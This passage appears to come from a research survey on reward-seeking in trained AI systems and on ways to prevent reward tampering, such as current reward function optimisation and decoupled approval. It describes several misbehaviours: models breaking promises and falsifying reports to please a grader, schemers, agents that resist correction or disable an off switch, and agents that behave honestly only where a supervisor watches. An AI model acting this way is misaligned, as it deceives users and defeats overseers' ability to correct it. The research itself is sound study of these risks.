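In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate even before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, and it then usually kept the promise even though leadership wanted the task done. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that the model valued honesty.

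In a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

### Grader awareness in Claude models

Anthropic has looked for related signs in its own models and reports them in the system cards that accompany its releases. Højmark and colleagues summarise several of these findings. During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their answers to it. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

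For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. The probes showed that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and this difference grew over training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its training reward fell and its behaviour changed. According to the model's card, these changes were mostly superficial, in style and presentation.

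A model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it, so the 5% figure is weak evidence about which reading Opus 4.8 has learned. The experiment on Fable 5 is stronger evidence, because it shows that the model's representation of the grader influenced its behavior. Højmark and colleagues regard the Anthropic results as consistent with the trend in o3, but not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

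### What a reward-seeker might ultimately want

The behavioural selection model is a way of reasoning about which motives training could produce. It treats an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. One can therefore predict which motives training favours by estimating how well the system would score with each.

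Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses this model to describe three kinds of motive that would all score about as well as possible:

- Fitness-seekers want training to select them, or want something that leads directly to selection, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that selection would help them achieve later, such as long-term power, so they please the grader as a means to it.
- Other systems have a patchwork of narrower motives that add up to high-scoring behaviour, such as one for passing tests and another for pleasing a reward model.

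If the grader has flaws, a system that does what its developers intend will score lower than systems that exploit those flaws. Inoculation prompting is meant to remove this disadvantage by permitting the exploits during training.

Scores alone don't determine which motive emerges, and a motive that would have scored well may never arise during training. Redwood Research suggests that training may favour a single goal that applies everywhere, because more situations reinforce it. A schemer also has to reason that reward is useful only as a means, and it might lose this extra reasoning step if training never exercised it. These arguments make fitness-seeking plausible without showing that it is likely.

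Fitness-seeking is broader than seeking reward. One fitness-seeker might want the highest reward for a whole episode, meaning the stretch of behaviour that training scores together. Another might care only about the return on its current action:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. If training gives a single, undiscounted reward at the end, every action has the same return as the whole episode, and the two fitness-seekers behave identically. So even a learner that clearly pursues the signal might have learned any of several versions of the proximal reading.

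A third kind of fitness-seeker wants influence over how the system behaves once it is in use, and is harder to catch because it would give up reward to get that influence. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a system full control over its own reward in an isolated environment. A pure reward-seeker should accept, while one that wants influence might refuse, since accepting could lead developers to withdraw the system. But even a reward-seeker may not trust the offer, and training it to pass such tests could just teach it to trust them less.

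Contrastive finetuning can't separate these motives either. A system that wants reward for its own sake and a schemer that needs high scores from the grader will both follow the grader while it is scoring them. The schemer's real goal is something other than the task or the signal, so its behaviour could change abruptly once the grader no longer matters to its plans.

Readers of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* debated whether o3's behaviour could rule out scheming. One commenter argued that only something close to a pure reward-seeker would follow such obvious hints, because a schemer would avoid revealing its misalignment. A co-author replied that the model had so far been trained only for capabilities, so a schemer might also go for the reward, having little reason to expect bad consequences from getting caught. The commenter still thought going for the reward would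 be a very bad idea for a coherent schemer. The transcripts don't settle the question, because the model's reasoning about reward is so convoluted that it supports almost any interpretation.

### How far to trust the measurements

The evidence that training increases reward-seeking comes from one run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues restrict their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. The conclusion may not hold for ordinary conversation or for projects that take an AI system days.

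Differences between the sets of documents could also affect the gap. The researchers matched the amount of text and kept the structure and tone similar, but the claim that a grader rewards double quotation marks might still be more plausible to a model than the claim that OpenAI's leadership insists on them. Such a bias could explain why the gap grew during training only if the bias grew too.

To check, the researchers asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents seemed on a scale from 1 to 20. The late checkpoint's ratings were 0.2 to 0.9 points lower for every authority and showed no sign of a growing bias towards the grader. The researchers consider this weak evidence, since a model's stated rating may differ from how much the training convinced it.

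A more serious doubt is that part of the increase in the gap may come from recall. Later checkpoints mentioned the invented facts more often in their reasoning. On ten of the task sets, the share of the longest answers that did so rose from about 1% to 11%. The facts they mentioned were almost always about the grader. The model may therefore have recalled the grader's preferences more readily while rarely considering what users wanted. In that case, it followed the grader without knowingly choosing the grader over the user.

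The researchers reran the analysis on only the answers in which the model recalled at least one preference correctly and got none wrong. The grader's gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each rival. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten task sets. The honesty results are harder to explain away because the effect is so large. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls leadership's demand for honesty and still breaks its promise to pass the tests, though the researchers picked that transcript by hand.

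Graders may also be more closely connected with programming than users or executives are. A good check would be to set the grader against PEP 8, Python's official style guide. The researchers suggest this experiment but have not run it.

Other concerns seem smaller. Most of the reported rates come from a single finetuned copy, but when the researchers repeated one setting five times with slightly different documents, the results differed by at most six points. They also searched about 80,000 answers for signs that a model suspected the planted facts were fake, and found one. More capable models may suspect this more often. Because the method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, a small gap on a new model could mean that the model had not learned the planted facts.

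### The baseline for other training methods

In the o3 run, the model moved towards the grader as training for capabilities continued. This is the clearest evidence of what a method for favouring the distal reading must overcome. If the method didn't affect this drift, the model would increasingly follow the signal. The starting point may not be neutral either, since gpt-oss-120b had a grader gap of 33 points before Redwood trained it to hack rewards.

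A fair test would give the same model the same training with and without the method, then compare the grader gaps at similar levels of capability. A fall in reward hacking would be weaker evidence. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the released o3 followed the hints less often than the late checkpoint did, but one author suspects that it often ignored them because it recognised an alignment test.

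The gap could also shrink for the wrong reason, such as the model forgetting the documents. Experimenters would need to confirm that the model can still identify what the grader rewards and does what the user wants anyway.

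## What changes if plans are judged by the current reward function?

A planner's main reason for rewriting its reward function is that the new version would score its future more generously. Under the standard objective, this works. At step k, the planner predicts the states that a course of action would lead to and adds up the rewards it would receive in them:

Σ R(S_t; θ_t), for t from k+1 to m

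Here S_t is the state of the world at step t, m is the last step, and θ_t stands for the settings of the reward function in force at step t. Current reward function optimisation changes one subscript:

Σ R(S_t; θ_k), for t from k+1 to m

The planner now scores every predicted state with the reward function it has while planning, even if carrying out the plan would replace that function.

Suppose a robot's reward function gives it between 0 and 1 at each step, depending on how clean the floor is. Over the next ten steps, the robot can clean, which earns 0.8 per step, or it can reprogram the function to return 1 every time and leave the floor in a state that the current function scores at 0.2. The standard objective gives 8 for cleaning and 10 for reprogramming. If the robot scores both plans with its current function, cleaning still gets 8, but reprogramming gets 2.

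### From Gödel machines to modifiable rewards

The idea goes back at least to *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003). A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite leads to higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. It can replace its utility function, the formula it uses to score futures, only if it proves that the new formula is better according to the old one.

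This rule protects the formula, whatever the formula refers to. Schmidhuber's typical example is the expected sum of future reward inputs, which is a proximal goal. In some environments, the machine would get the most reward by endlessly repeating one action that stimulates a "pleasure center". Schmidhuber notes that the machine might then delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

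Several researchers took up the problem in 2011. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* argued that maximising expected reward does not match human goals, and proposed agents that apply a utility function to their whole history of actions and observations. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied agents that can modify their own code. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* argued that an agent that judges its options by its present utility function will not choose to change that function.

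Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. They imagine a general-purpose agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility function to a constant 1. What it does next depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the function that will be in force by then. Its best policy is to type the command immediately, which earns the highest possible total whatever moves it plays afterwards. In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to keep collecting that score.
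- An ignorant agent scores the future with its current function but assumes that its current policy will stay in charge. It is indifferent to the command, and might type it or damage its own circuits by accident.
- A realistic agent also uses its current function, but it predicts how its modified self would behave. It leaves the command alone, because a future self that scored 1 regardless would play worse chess.

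Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later switches to will choose equally good actions according to the original function. Switching to a worse policy would lower the expected score of the action that causes the switch, so an optimal agent would not take that action. Hibbard had proved only that at least one optimal policy avoids self-modification, whereas this theorem covers all optimal policies.

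The theorem does not cover changes to the reward function's inputs. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the agent might still modify the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

### Causal influence diagrams

In the 2021 version of their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues called this family of ideas current reward function optimisation and analysed it with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of decision problems. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds the quantities it maximises, and circles everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow shows what the agent knows when it decides.

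The agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows, solid or dotted, runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. If every chain from that thing to a reward also passes through one of the agent's later decisions, the agent's only possible reason to influence it is to make it more informative. A chain shows only that an incentive is possible, because an arrow can stand for a very weak effect or none.

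In the standard problem, two short chains lead from the first action, A_1, to the next reward, R_2:

A_1 → S_2 → R_2

A_1 → θ_2 → R_2

Designers want the first chain, in which the agent changes the world and the change earns reward. The second chain is reward tampering. Scoring S_2 with θ_1 instead of θ_2 removes the arrow from θ_2 to R_2, which breaks the second chain. θ_1 was fixed before the agent acted, so the agent can't influence it.

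Ward, Everitt and colleagues apply the same diagrams to systems that learn from human feedback, such as a recommender that maximises likes. Recommendations can change the user's preferences, which in turn affect likes, so the recommender may have an incentive to manipulate those preferences. An assistant that warns the user of manipulation leaves this causal chain in place. A path-specific objective excludes the chain by calculating the benefit of a recommendation as if it had no effect on the user's preferences.

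They contrast this with penalising the recommender for changing the user's preferences, which could lead it to stop the user from developing new interests. Similarly, some agents that use their current reward function try to keep it as it is, while others ignore changes to it.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a gridworld, a simple simulated world made of square tiles. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is:

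R_t = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each parameter is either −1 or +1, and the agent can flip it by standing on a particular tile. When the agent visits another tile, which represents the user, the parameters change to the values the user intended, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The initial reward function is wrong because it rewards rocks instead of diamonds.

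A standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything. The other two agents both judge their plans by the current function, but under different assumptions about who will carry those plans out.

The reward function can change between steps, so an agent that always uses the current one may work against its own earlier actions. It might push rocks into the goal area and later remove them to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency, or TI. A TI-considering agent plans for it, like the realistic agent in the chess example. It works backwards from the last step, calculating what it would do in future under each possible reward function, and uses the result to choose its present action. In the gridworld, it foresees that visiting the user would make it collect diamonds, which its current function penalises, so it avoids the user and the parameter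 tiles and gathers rocks.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current reward function would control all its future actions, so it doesn't need to predict changes to the function. It sees no disadvantage in meeting the user, so it doesn't avoid the user on its way to the rocks. The visit changes its function, and from the next step it plans to collect diamonds.

The table compares the outcomes when there are two rocks, one diamond and a goal area with room for all three. It gives the reward per step once the agent has finished collecting.

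| Agent | What it collects | Reward under its own function | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Everything | 3 | −1 |
| TI-considering | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | One diamond | 1 | 1 |

The TI-considering agent does worst by the intended measure, even though it never tampers with its parameters. It protects its initial reward function from everyone, including the user who wants to correct it. Everitt and colleagues described related problems in 2016. If a realistic agent is supposed to learn its values through changes to its utility function, it will have an incentive to become an agent that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility.

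The TI-ignoring agent accepts correction but doesn't seek it. If the user stood in a distant corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep collecting rocks. It also has no reason to avoid the parameter tiles, so it might flip a parameter by accident if a tile lay on its route. Designers therefore have to choose between protecting the function from accidents and keeping it open to correction.

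### Three assumptions

Removing one arrow from the diagram is enough only if no other chain leads from the reward function to the agent's score. Everitt and colleagues state three assumptions that rule out other chains.

The first assumption is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can inspect the function. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an advanced AI might change its utility function to make its promises or threats more credible, or to resist blackmail. Suppose a trader will supply diamonds only to agents whose reward function penalises theft. An agent that currently values diamonds then has a reason to add that penalty, because the change scores well under its current function.

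The reward function must also be uninformative, meaning changes to it reveal nothing about how the world will develop. If the user knows where the diamonds are and tends to react when the settings change, a TI-considering agent might change a setting just to learn from the reaction. A TI-ignoring agent does not need this assumption, because it plans as if it will never observe its future reward functions.

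Finally, the function must be state-based. Its score for a future step can depend on the rocks and diamonds at that step, but not on the settings in force by then. A designer could easily break this assumption by writing a function that awards a point whenever "the reward counter goes up". The counter goes up faster after tampering, so the current function would give tampering a high score. Schmidhuber's example of a utility function has the same flaw, because it adds up whatever rewards arrive.

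If all three assumptions hold, the only incentive a TI-considering agent can have regarding its reward function is to preserve it. If the first and third hold, a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence the function at all. Everitt and colleagues accept that real systems may not fully satisfy the assumptions and suggest judging each case separately.

### Which algorithms ignore interference?

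Most learning algorithms have no setting for whether to consider or ignore future changes. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied the related question of how common algorithms respond when something overrides their chosen actions, such as a supervisor blocking a dangerous move or a damaged motor failing to carry out a command.

Q-learning ignores such overrides. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it moves its estimate of the action's value, Q(s, a), towards:

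r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is taken over all possible next actions a′, and γ is the discount factor. The estimate uses the value of the best next action even if a supervisor would block it, so the agent has no incentive to avoid the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state.

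Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the value of one particular next action instead of the maximum. In the "virtual" version, this action is drawn from the agent's policy, so the algorithm ignores overrides, as Q-learning does. In the "empirical" version, it is the action that was actually executed, so the algorithm takes future overrides into account. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a whole policy and favour those that score best, take every effect of an override into account.

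To compare the algorithms, Langlois and Everitt built an environment in which an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. In either place, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Honest completion earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 point more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. The environment also reverses the agent's choice of place 10% of the time.

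All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards in the table follow from the payoffs.

| Algorithm | Preferred place | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

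An agent that always completed the task honestly and preferred reality would average 1.8. Evolution strategies scored higher by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt say the agents with the lowest reward are arguably preferable, because they make the flaw in the scoring obvious.

In another test, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, whereas the other two algorithms learned to disable it. In a test with a bottle of whisky, which gave a small reward but made the agent's later moves erratic, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky and the other two avoided it. An algorithm that doesn't account for interference by a supervisor also doesn't account for damage it does to itself, unless the designers treat the two differently.

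Everitt and colleagues take these results to suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and that some versions of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering. The analogy is limited because the experiments modified actions but not the reward function. The r in the Q-learning formula is the reward received from whichever function was in force at the time. A Q-learner that could see the parameter tiles in the gridworld would therefore learn that flipping them brings more reward. To make it use its current function, engineers would have to recalculate each step's reward with that function before updating the estimates.

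### Learning what the user intended

An agent can also avoid tampering if it maximises a quantity it can't change. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to arrange this, both of which let the agent plan for corrections without resisting them.

A direct learning agent treats the intended reward function, θ*, as a hidden fact about the user. Whatever the user says or does is evidence about it, which the agent weighs with Bayes' rule:

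P(θ* | data) ∝ P(θ*) × P(data | θ*)

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the user wants rocks or diamonds, and that each correct item in the goal area is worth 1 per step and each wrong item −1. If it fetches a rock immediately, its expected reward is 0. If it asks the user first, it can expect 1 per step from then on, so it goes to the user as soon as possible. An agent programmed to form its best guess about θ* and plan with that would be a TI-ignoring agent. To see the value of asking, the agent has to predict what it would learn in each possible future.

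*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that are unsure of their own values. Under broad conditions, pausing to refine those values has strictly positive expected utility. But Everitt and colleagues point out that the incentive to learn might lead a direct learner to forcefully interrogate the user.

This approach requires the designer to supply both the prior P(θ*) and the likelihood P(data | θ*), which specifies what the user would do for each thing they might want. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn the likelihood from experience within this model. One suggestion is to assume that users act roughly rationally, but that assumption doesn't cover data the agent has tampered with. If the likelihood is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

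The other approach uses a counterfactual reward function. The designer chooses a safe policy that has little influence on the user, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent then asks what reward function it would have been given if it had followed the safe policy, and uses that function to score what it actually does. To evaluate a plan, it goes through these steps:

1. It predicts the states that the plan would lead to and any changes to the reward function.
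2. It infers what the user probably intends.
3. It simulates how the user would have set the reward function under the safe policy.
4. It scores the states from the first step with the function from the third.

In the gridworld, the user would have set the reward function to reward diamonds, so the agent collects diamonds. The agent gains nothing by flipping the parameter tiles, because it would not have flipped them under the safe policy.

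The designer no longer has to write down how the user's behaviour depends on their wishes, provided the agent can learn this relationship from experience and it is the same in the real and imagined worlds. But the designer has to find a safe policy. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy. This could happen if the user was responding to something the agent did. Both approaches can require a lot of computation.

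Everitt and colleagues suggest combining methods for learning the intended reward with TI-ignoring planning. The agent would learn about the intended reward but ignore future changes to its learning process when planning. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace it with a process that always returned the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

### What does the current function refer to?

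In the gridworld, the reward function receives the true number of rocks and diamonds, but a robot's reward function receives something like a camera image. Suppose the engineers with the magic box store a function that reads the number in the image, and the planner uses it to judge a plan to hold up a sheet of paper marked 1 in front of the camera. The planner predicts an image of a 1, so the function returns 1 and the plan gets full marks, even though it leaves the function unchanged.

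*A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* makes the same objection to replacing AIXI's rewards with a utility function over its whole history of actions and observations. The function still has access only to what the agent sees, so the agent would benefit from controlling what it sees. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau call a device that gives an agent this control a delusion box. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the function's inputs as a separate problem, and one of their proposals is to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world rather than its raw observations.

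The method also needs a function that the planner can query about states that have not yet occurred. This is easy if the function is a program. It is harder if the reward comes from a person, because nobody can score every future the planner simulates. In that case, engineers would usually use the rewards received so far to train a reward model, a network that predicts the reward for any state.

The original ambiguity then returns, because a reward model trained on episodes without tampering could learn to track either the number on the box or the number in the image. Only a model that tracks the image would give full reward to an imagined sheet of paper marked 1. Under current reward function optimisation, the planner uses whichever model it has.

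Updating the reward model can make this worse. If a sheet of paper marked 1 covers the camera by accident, training on that episode pushes the model towards basing reward on the camera's image. Plans at the next step are judged by the updated model, which may now give a high score to holding up paper. A TI-ignoring agent would not try to prevent this change. Freezing the model after training on episodes where the camera was uncovered would prevent the drift, but it would also block later corrections and preserve a proximal reading if the model had already learned one.

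A learned reward model can turn the planner back into a standard agent. If the model is trained in the gridworld on episodes in which the parameters sometimes flip, and it can see the parameter tiles, it will predict reward best by learning the full formula, with both parameters as inputs. It will then correctly predict that flipping them leads to more reward. A model trained only on episodes with the initial parameters will learn that rocks are good and diamonds are bad, and will predict no benefit from flipping anything. The same architecture can therefore produce either agent, depending on the training episodes. DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play Go and Atari games by planning with a learned model, also predicts the reward that will arrive, so its design doesn't guarantee the protection that a fixed reward function provides.

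Planning hard against a learned reward function is also risky. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* concludes that a stand-in for the true reward must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimise. It suggests that learned reward functions may be best seen as aids to training a policy, not as specifications to optimise, though it adds that its strict definitions weaken this conclusion.

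In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, written in 2013, Yampolskiy was sceptical of the wider hope that capable machines would choose not to tamper with their rewards, and considered the problem unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain level of ability. The theorem about realistic agents answers part of this doubt, since it shows that an agent may be able to rewrite its utility function but have no reason to. It leaves open whether the agent will instead feed the function misleading inputs.

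### Planners and trained networks

The method changes what a planner pursues if the planner actually chooses actions by this formula. If the function refers to the state of the floor and the planner's world model represents the floor correctly, the planner pursues a clean floor. The designers have supplied the distal reading, and the method stops the planner from replacing it with an easier goal.

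Language models trained with policy gradients do not score their plans with an explicit function, but trainers can still apply the same principle when they score the models' output. For example, the models that Redwood Research trained to hack rewards learned to edit the test files that checked their code. A trainer could score the finished code with a saved copy of the original tests, which is equivalent to using θ_k instead of θ_t. Editing the files would then earn no reward.

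The updates would then stop reinforcing edits to the tests, but a model that aims for high marks would also stop making those edits, since they would no longer raise its marks. It could still write code that passes the original tests without solving the problem. Grading with the original tests removes one way to tamper, but it doesn't give the model a reason to aim for good code. To learn whether it also reduces reward-seeking, researchers would have to compare grader gaps between models trained with the original tests and models trained with the editable ones.

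### The missing experiments

Few experiments have directly tested current reward function optimisation. Everitt and colleagues worked out what an optimal agent of each kind would do in their gridworld, and they describe testing the designs in practice as an important next step. Langlois and Everitt did train agents, but their experiments concerned overridden actions in very small environments.

A more informative experiment would use an agent that learns a model of its world and a reward model, then trains its policy on imagined episodes. Researchers would first train it with an accurate camera, then give it a sheet of paper that could cover the camera. They would compare three versions of the agent: one whose reward model keeps learning from incoming rewards, one whose reward model is frozen, and one that uses a hand-written function of the true state. The third version would show how well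 the method works when the designers supply the distal reading themselves. If the frozen version covered the camera and the third did not, the fault would lie in what the reward model had learned from accurate data. If the frozen version left the camera uncovered but the first began to cover it, freezing would have prevented a shift towards the proximal reading.

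## What changes if the judged action is not the executed action?

Current reward function optimisation needs a planner that scores its plans with an explicit function, but most trained networks just repeat whatever scored well. Tampering scores well because its score arrives through the channel it has just corrupted. Decoupled approval, a method from Uesato and colleagues, breaks this link by having the supervisor judge a different action from the one the agent carries out.

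An agent could send the supervisor a description of each action it proposes and wait for a score before acting. If the action then corrupted the reward channel, the corruption would come too late to change that action's score. But few supervisors could keep up with an agent that acts several times a second. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without requiring the supervisor to keep pace with the agent.

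### One action to execute, another to judge

At each step, the agent is in some state s and the algorithm does the following:

1. It samples an action a from the policy and, independently, another action k from the same policy. The action k is the query.
2. The agent carries out a, which takes the world to a new state s′.
3. The supervisor gives its approval for carrying out k in state s, written δ(s, k).
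4. The approval travels through the reward channel, which a may have corrupted, and arrives as the number d.
5. The algorithm updates the policy as if the agent had carried out k:

θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s)

This is the usual policy-gradient update with k in place of a. If a and k were always the same action, it would be ordinary training on approval.

The algorithm is also myopic, meaning it reinforces each action by its own score and ignores the scores of later steps. It can ignore later scores because the approval for an action already reflects that action's long-term consequences.

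### Why the corruption cancels out

The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the query was:

d = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

The added amount, c(s′), can be as large as you like, and it can depend on what the agent has just done, since that determines s′. It can't depend on k. Under this assumption, the average update is:

E[d · ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

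The last term splits into a product of two averages because the algorithm chose k independently of a, and therefore independently of s′. The second of those averages is zero for every policy:

E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) · ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible queries. The queries' probabilities always add up to 1, so an update can't raise all of them at once. If every query earns an extra 10 points, the effects of those points on the update cancel on average, leaving the same average update that an agent with a perfectly secure channel would receive.

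In ordinary training, the update changes the probability of the same action that changes s′. This makes the corruption and the gradient vary together, so the term doesn't split, and actions that lead to more corruption become more likely.

The proof only requires the supervisor to prefer the intended action, not to recognise tampering. This is useful because a supervisor is unlikely to think of every way a capable agent could tamper.

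Uesato and colleagues use this result to show that a simple policy mixing two fixed strategies has aligned update incentives, meaning that the average update never lowers expected approval. They don't prove that a neural network trained this way will reach the best policy, since training can get stuck at a worse one.

### Gathering and tampering

Suppose an agent can gather apples, which has an approval of 1, or tamper, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to any feedback that arrives on that step. In ordinary training on approval, gathering receives 1 and tampering receives 10, so the agent learns to tamper.

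Decoupling allows four combinations of executed action and query. Suppose a single parameter z sets the probability of tampering through the logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The gradient of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p for a query about tampering and −p for a query about gathering. The table shows the case where p is 0.5 and all four combinations are equally likely.

| Executed action | Query | Feedback received | Push towards tampering |
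|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | Gather | 1 | −0.5 |
| Gather | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Gather | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | +5 |

With decoupling, the average push is −0.25, so the agent moves towards gathering. Ordinary training produces only the rows in which the two actions match, which average +2.25. For other values of p, the average push is −p(1 − p) with decoupling and 9p(1 − p) without it.

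Tampering no longer biases training, but it still adds noise because the individual updates are much larger than their average. An agent may therefore need many samples before the small advantage of gathering becomes clear.

Uesato and colleagues ran this example 100 times from random starting points. With decoupling, the policy-gradient agent favoured gathering on more than 80% of steps in 95% of runs. Without decoupling, it did so in none. In the decoupled runs that failed, the agent started with such a strong preference for tampering that it hardly ever tried anything else. They also generated 1,000 random worlds with ten states and four actions each. The decoupled agent earned more than 80% of its approver's true return in all of them, compared with 35% for the agent without decoupling.

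### How Q-learning can undo the decoupling

The Q-learning version keeps a running estimate of the feedback for each query and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Like the policy-gradient version, it samples the query and the executed action independently, but in the same two-action example it often learns to tamper unless the designers add a correction.

Suppose the agent currently prefers tampering and picks it 90% of the time. Tampering then adds 9 to the feedback on average, so queries about gathering return about 10 and queries about tampering about 9. The estimate for gathering slowly rises above the estimate for tampering, and the agent starts picking gathering 90% of the time.

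Now tampering adds only 1 on average, and queries about gathering return about 2. Since most queries are now about gathering, the estimate for gathering falls quickly. The estimate for tampering is still close to 9 because the agent rarely updates it, so the agent goes back to tampering.

The query and the executed action are independent at any one moment but correlated over the whole of training, because both depend on the same changing policy. Because of this confounding, queries about tampering tend to fall in periods when the agent is tampering.

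The correction divides each update by the probability of the query, so rarer queries get larger updates and both estimates move at the same average rate. The policy-gradient version doesn't need it, because the gradient of the log-probability is already larger for rarer queries. With the correction, 98% of runs favoured gathering on more than 80% of steps. Without it, 15% did, and with no decoupling, none did.

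The corrected and uncorrected versions received the same kind of feedback from the same supervisor but learned opposite behaviour. Uesato and colleagues conclude that knowing the feedback function isn't enough to know what a learning algorithm optimises.

### A simulator in which reward is a pair of blocks

Most simulators give the agent its reward directly, so the agent can't tamper with it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator built at DeepMind without a separate reward channel. A program that stands in for the supervisor writes each feedback number into a register, an object in the simulated room, and the agent's training algorithm reads it from there.

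The main type of register stores a number as the distance along one axis between two blocks, a base block and an offset block. To write a number, the program moves the offset block to a position measured from where the base block originally stood. To read it, the program compares the current positions of both blocks. The next write corrects the offset block's position if the agent knocks it, but if the agent pushes the base block 5 units further away, every later reading is 5 too high.

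The simulator also calculates the true reward from its internal state. Experimenters use this reward to evaluate the agent, and the agent never sees it.

In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent collects apples from a first-person view. Small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first.

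Uesato and colleagues took their approval scores from a network that had learned the task with secure rewards and had not been trained to penalise tampering. They counted an episode as tampered with if the register's reading ever differed from the correct number by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
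| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards disturbed the registers in 6% of episodes, presumably by bumping into them, since it had nothing to gain from them. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered with them no more often.

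Most of the improvement came from moving from standard training to approval, which cut tampering from 78% to 18% or 26%. Decoupling removed another 12 to 14 percentage points. Myopia explains part of the first drop. An approval agent without decoupling gathered apples and tampered only when its route took it past a register, which it threw to get a high reading before going back to gathering apples.

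The approval agents also had a much more helpful signal. Their scores came from a network that could already do the task, while the standard agent had to learn it from rewards. Myopia may therefore not be the only cause of the drop from 78%.

Each result is an average over only two training runs. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 points between runs, except for standard reinforcement learning, where they varied by 20 points across three runs. Differences of 12 to 14 points are probably real in this environment, but two runs can't show how often training would go badly wrong. Returns varied by up to 1 between runs, so the policy-gradient agent's improvement from 13.4 to 13.7 may be due to chance.

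In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the approver had learned to penalise tampering. Every approval agent tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, so the task could not show a benefit from decoupling. Standard reinforcement learning agents tampered in 68%. The evidence that decoupling helps in a 3D world therefore comes only from Unlock Door.

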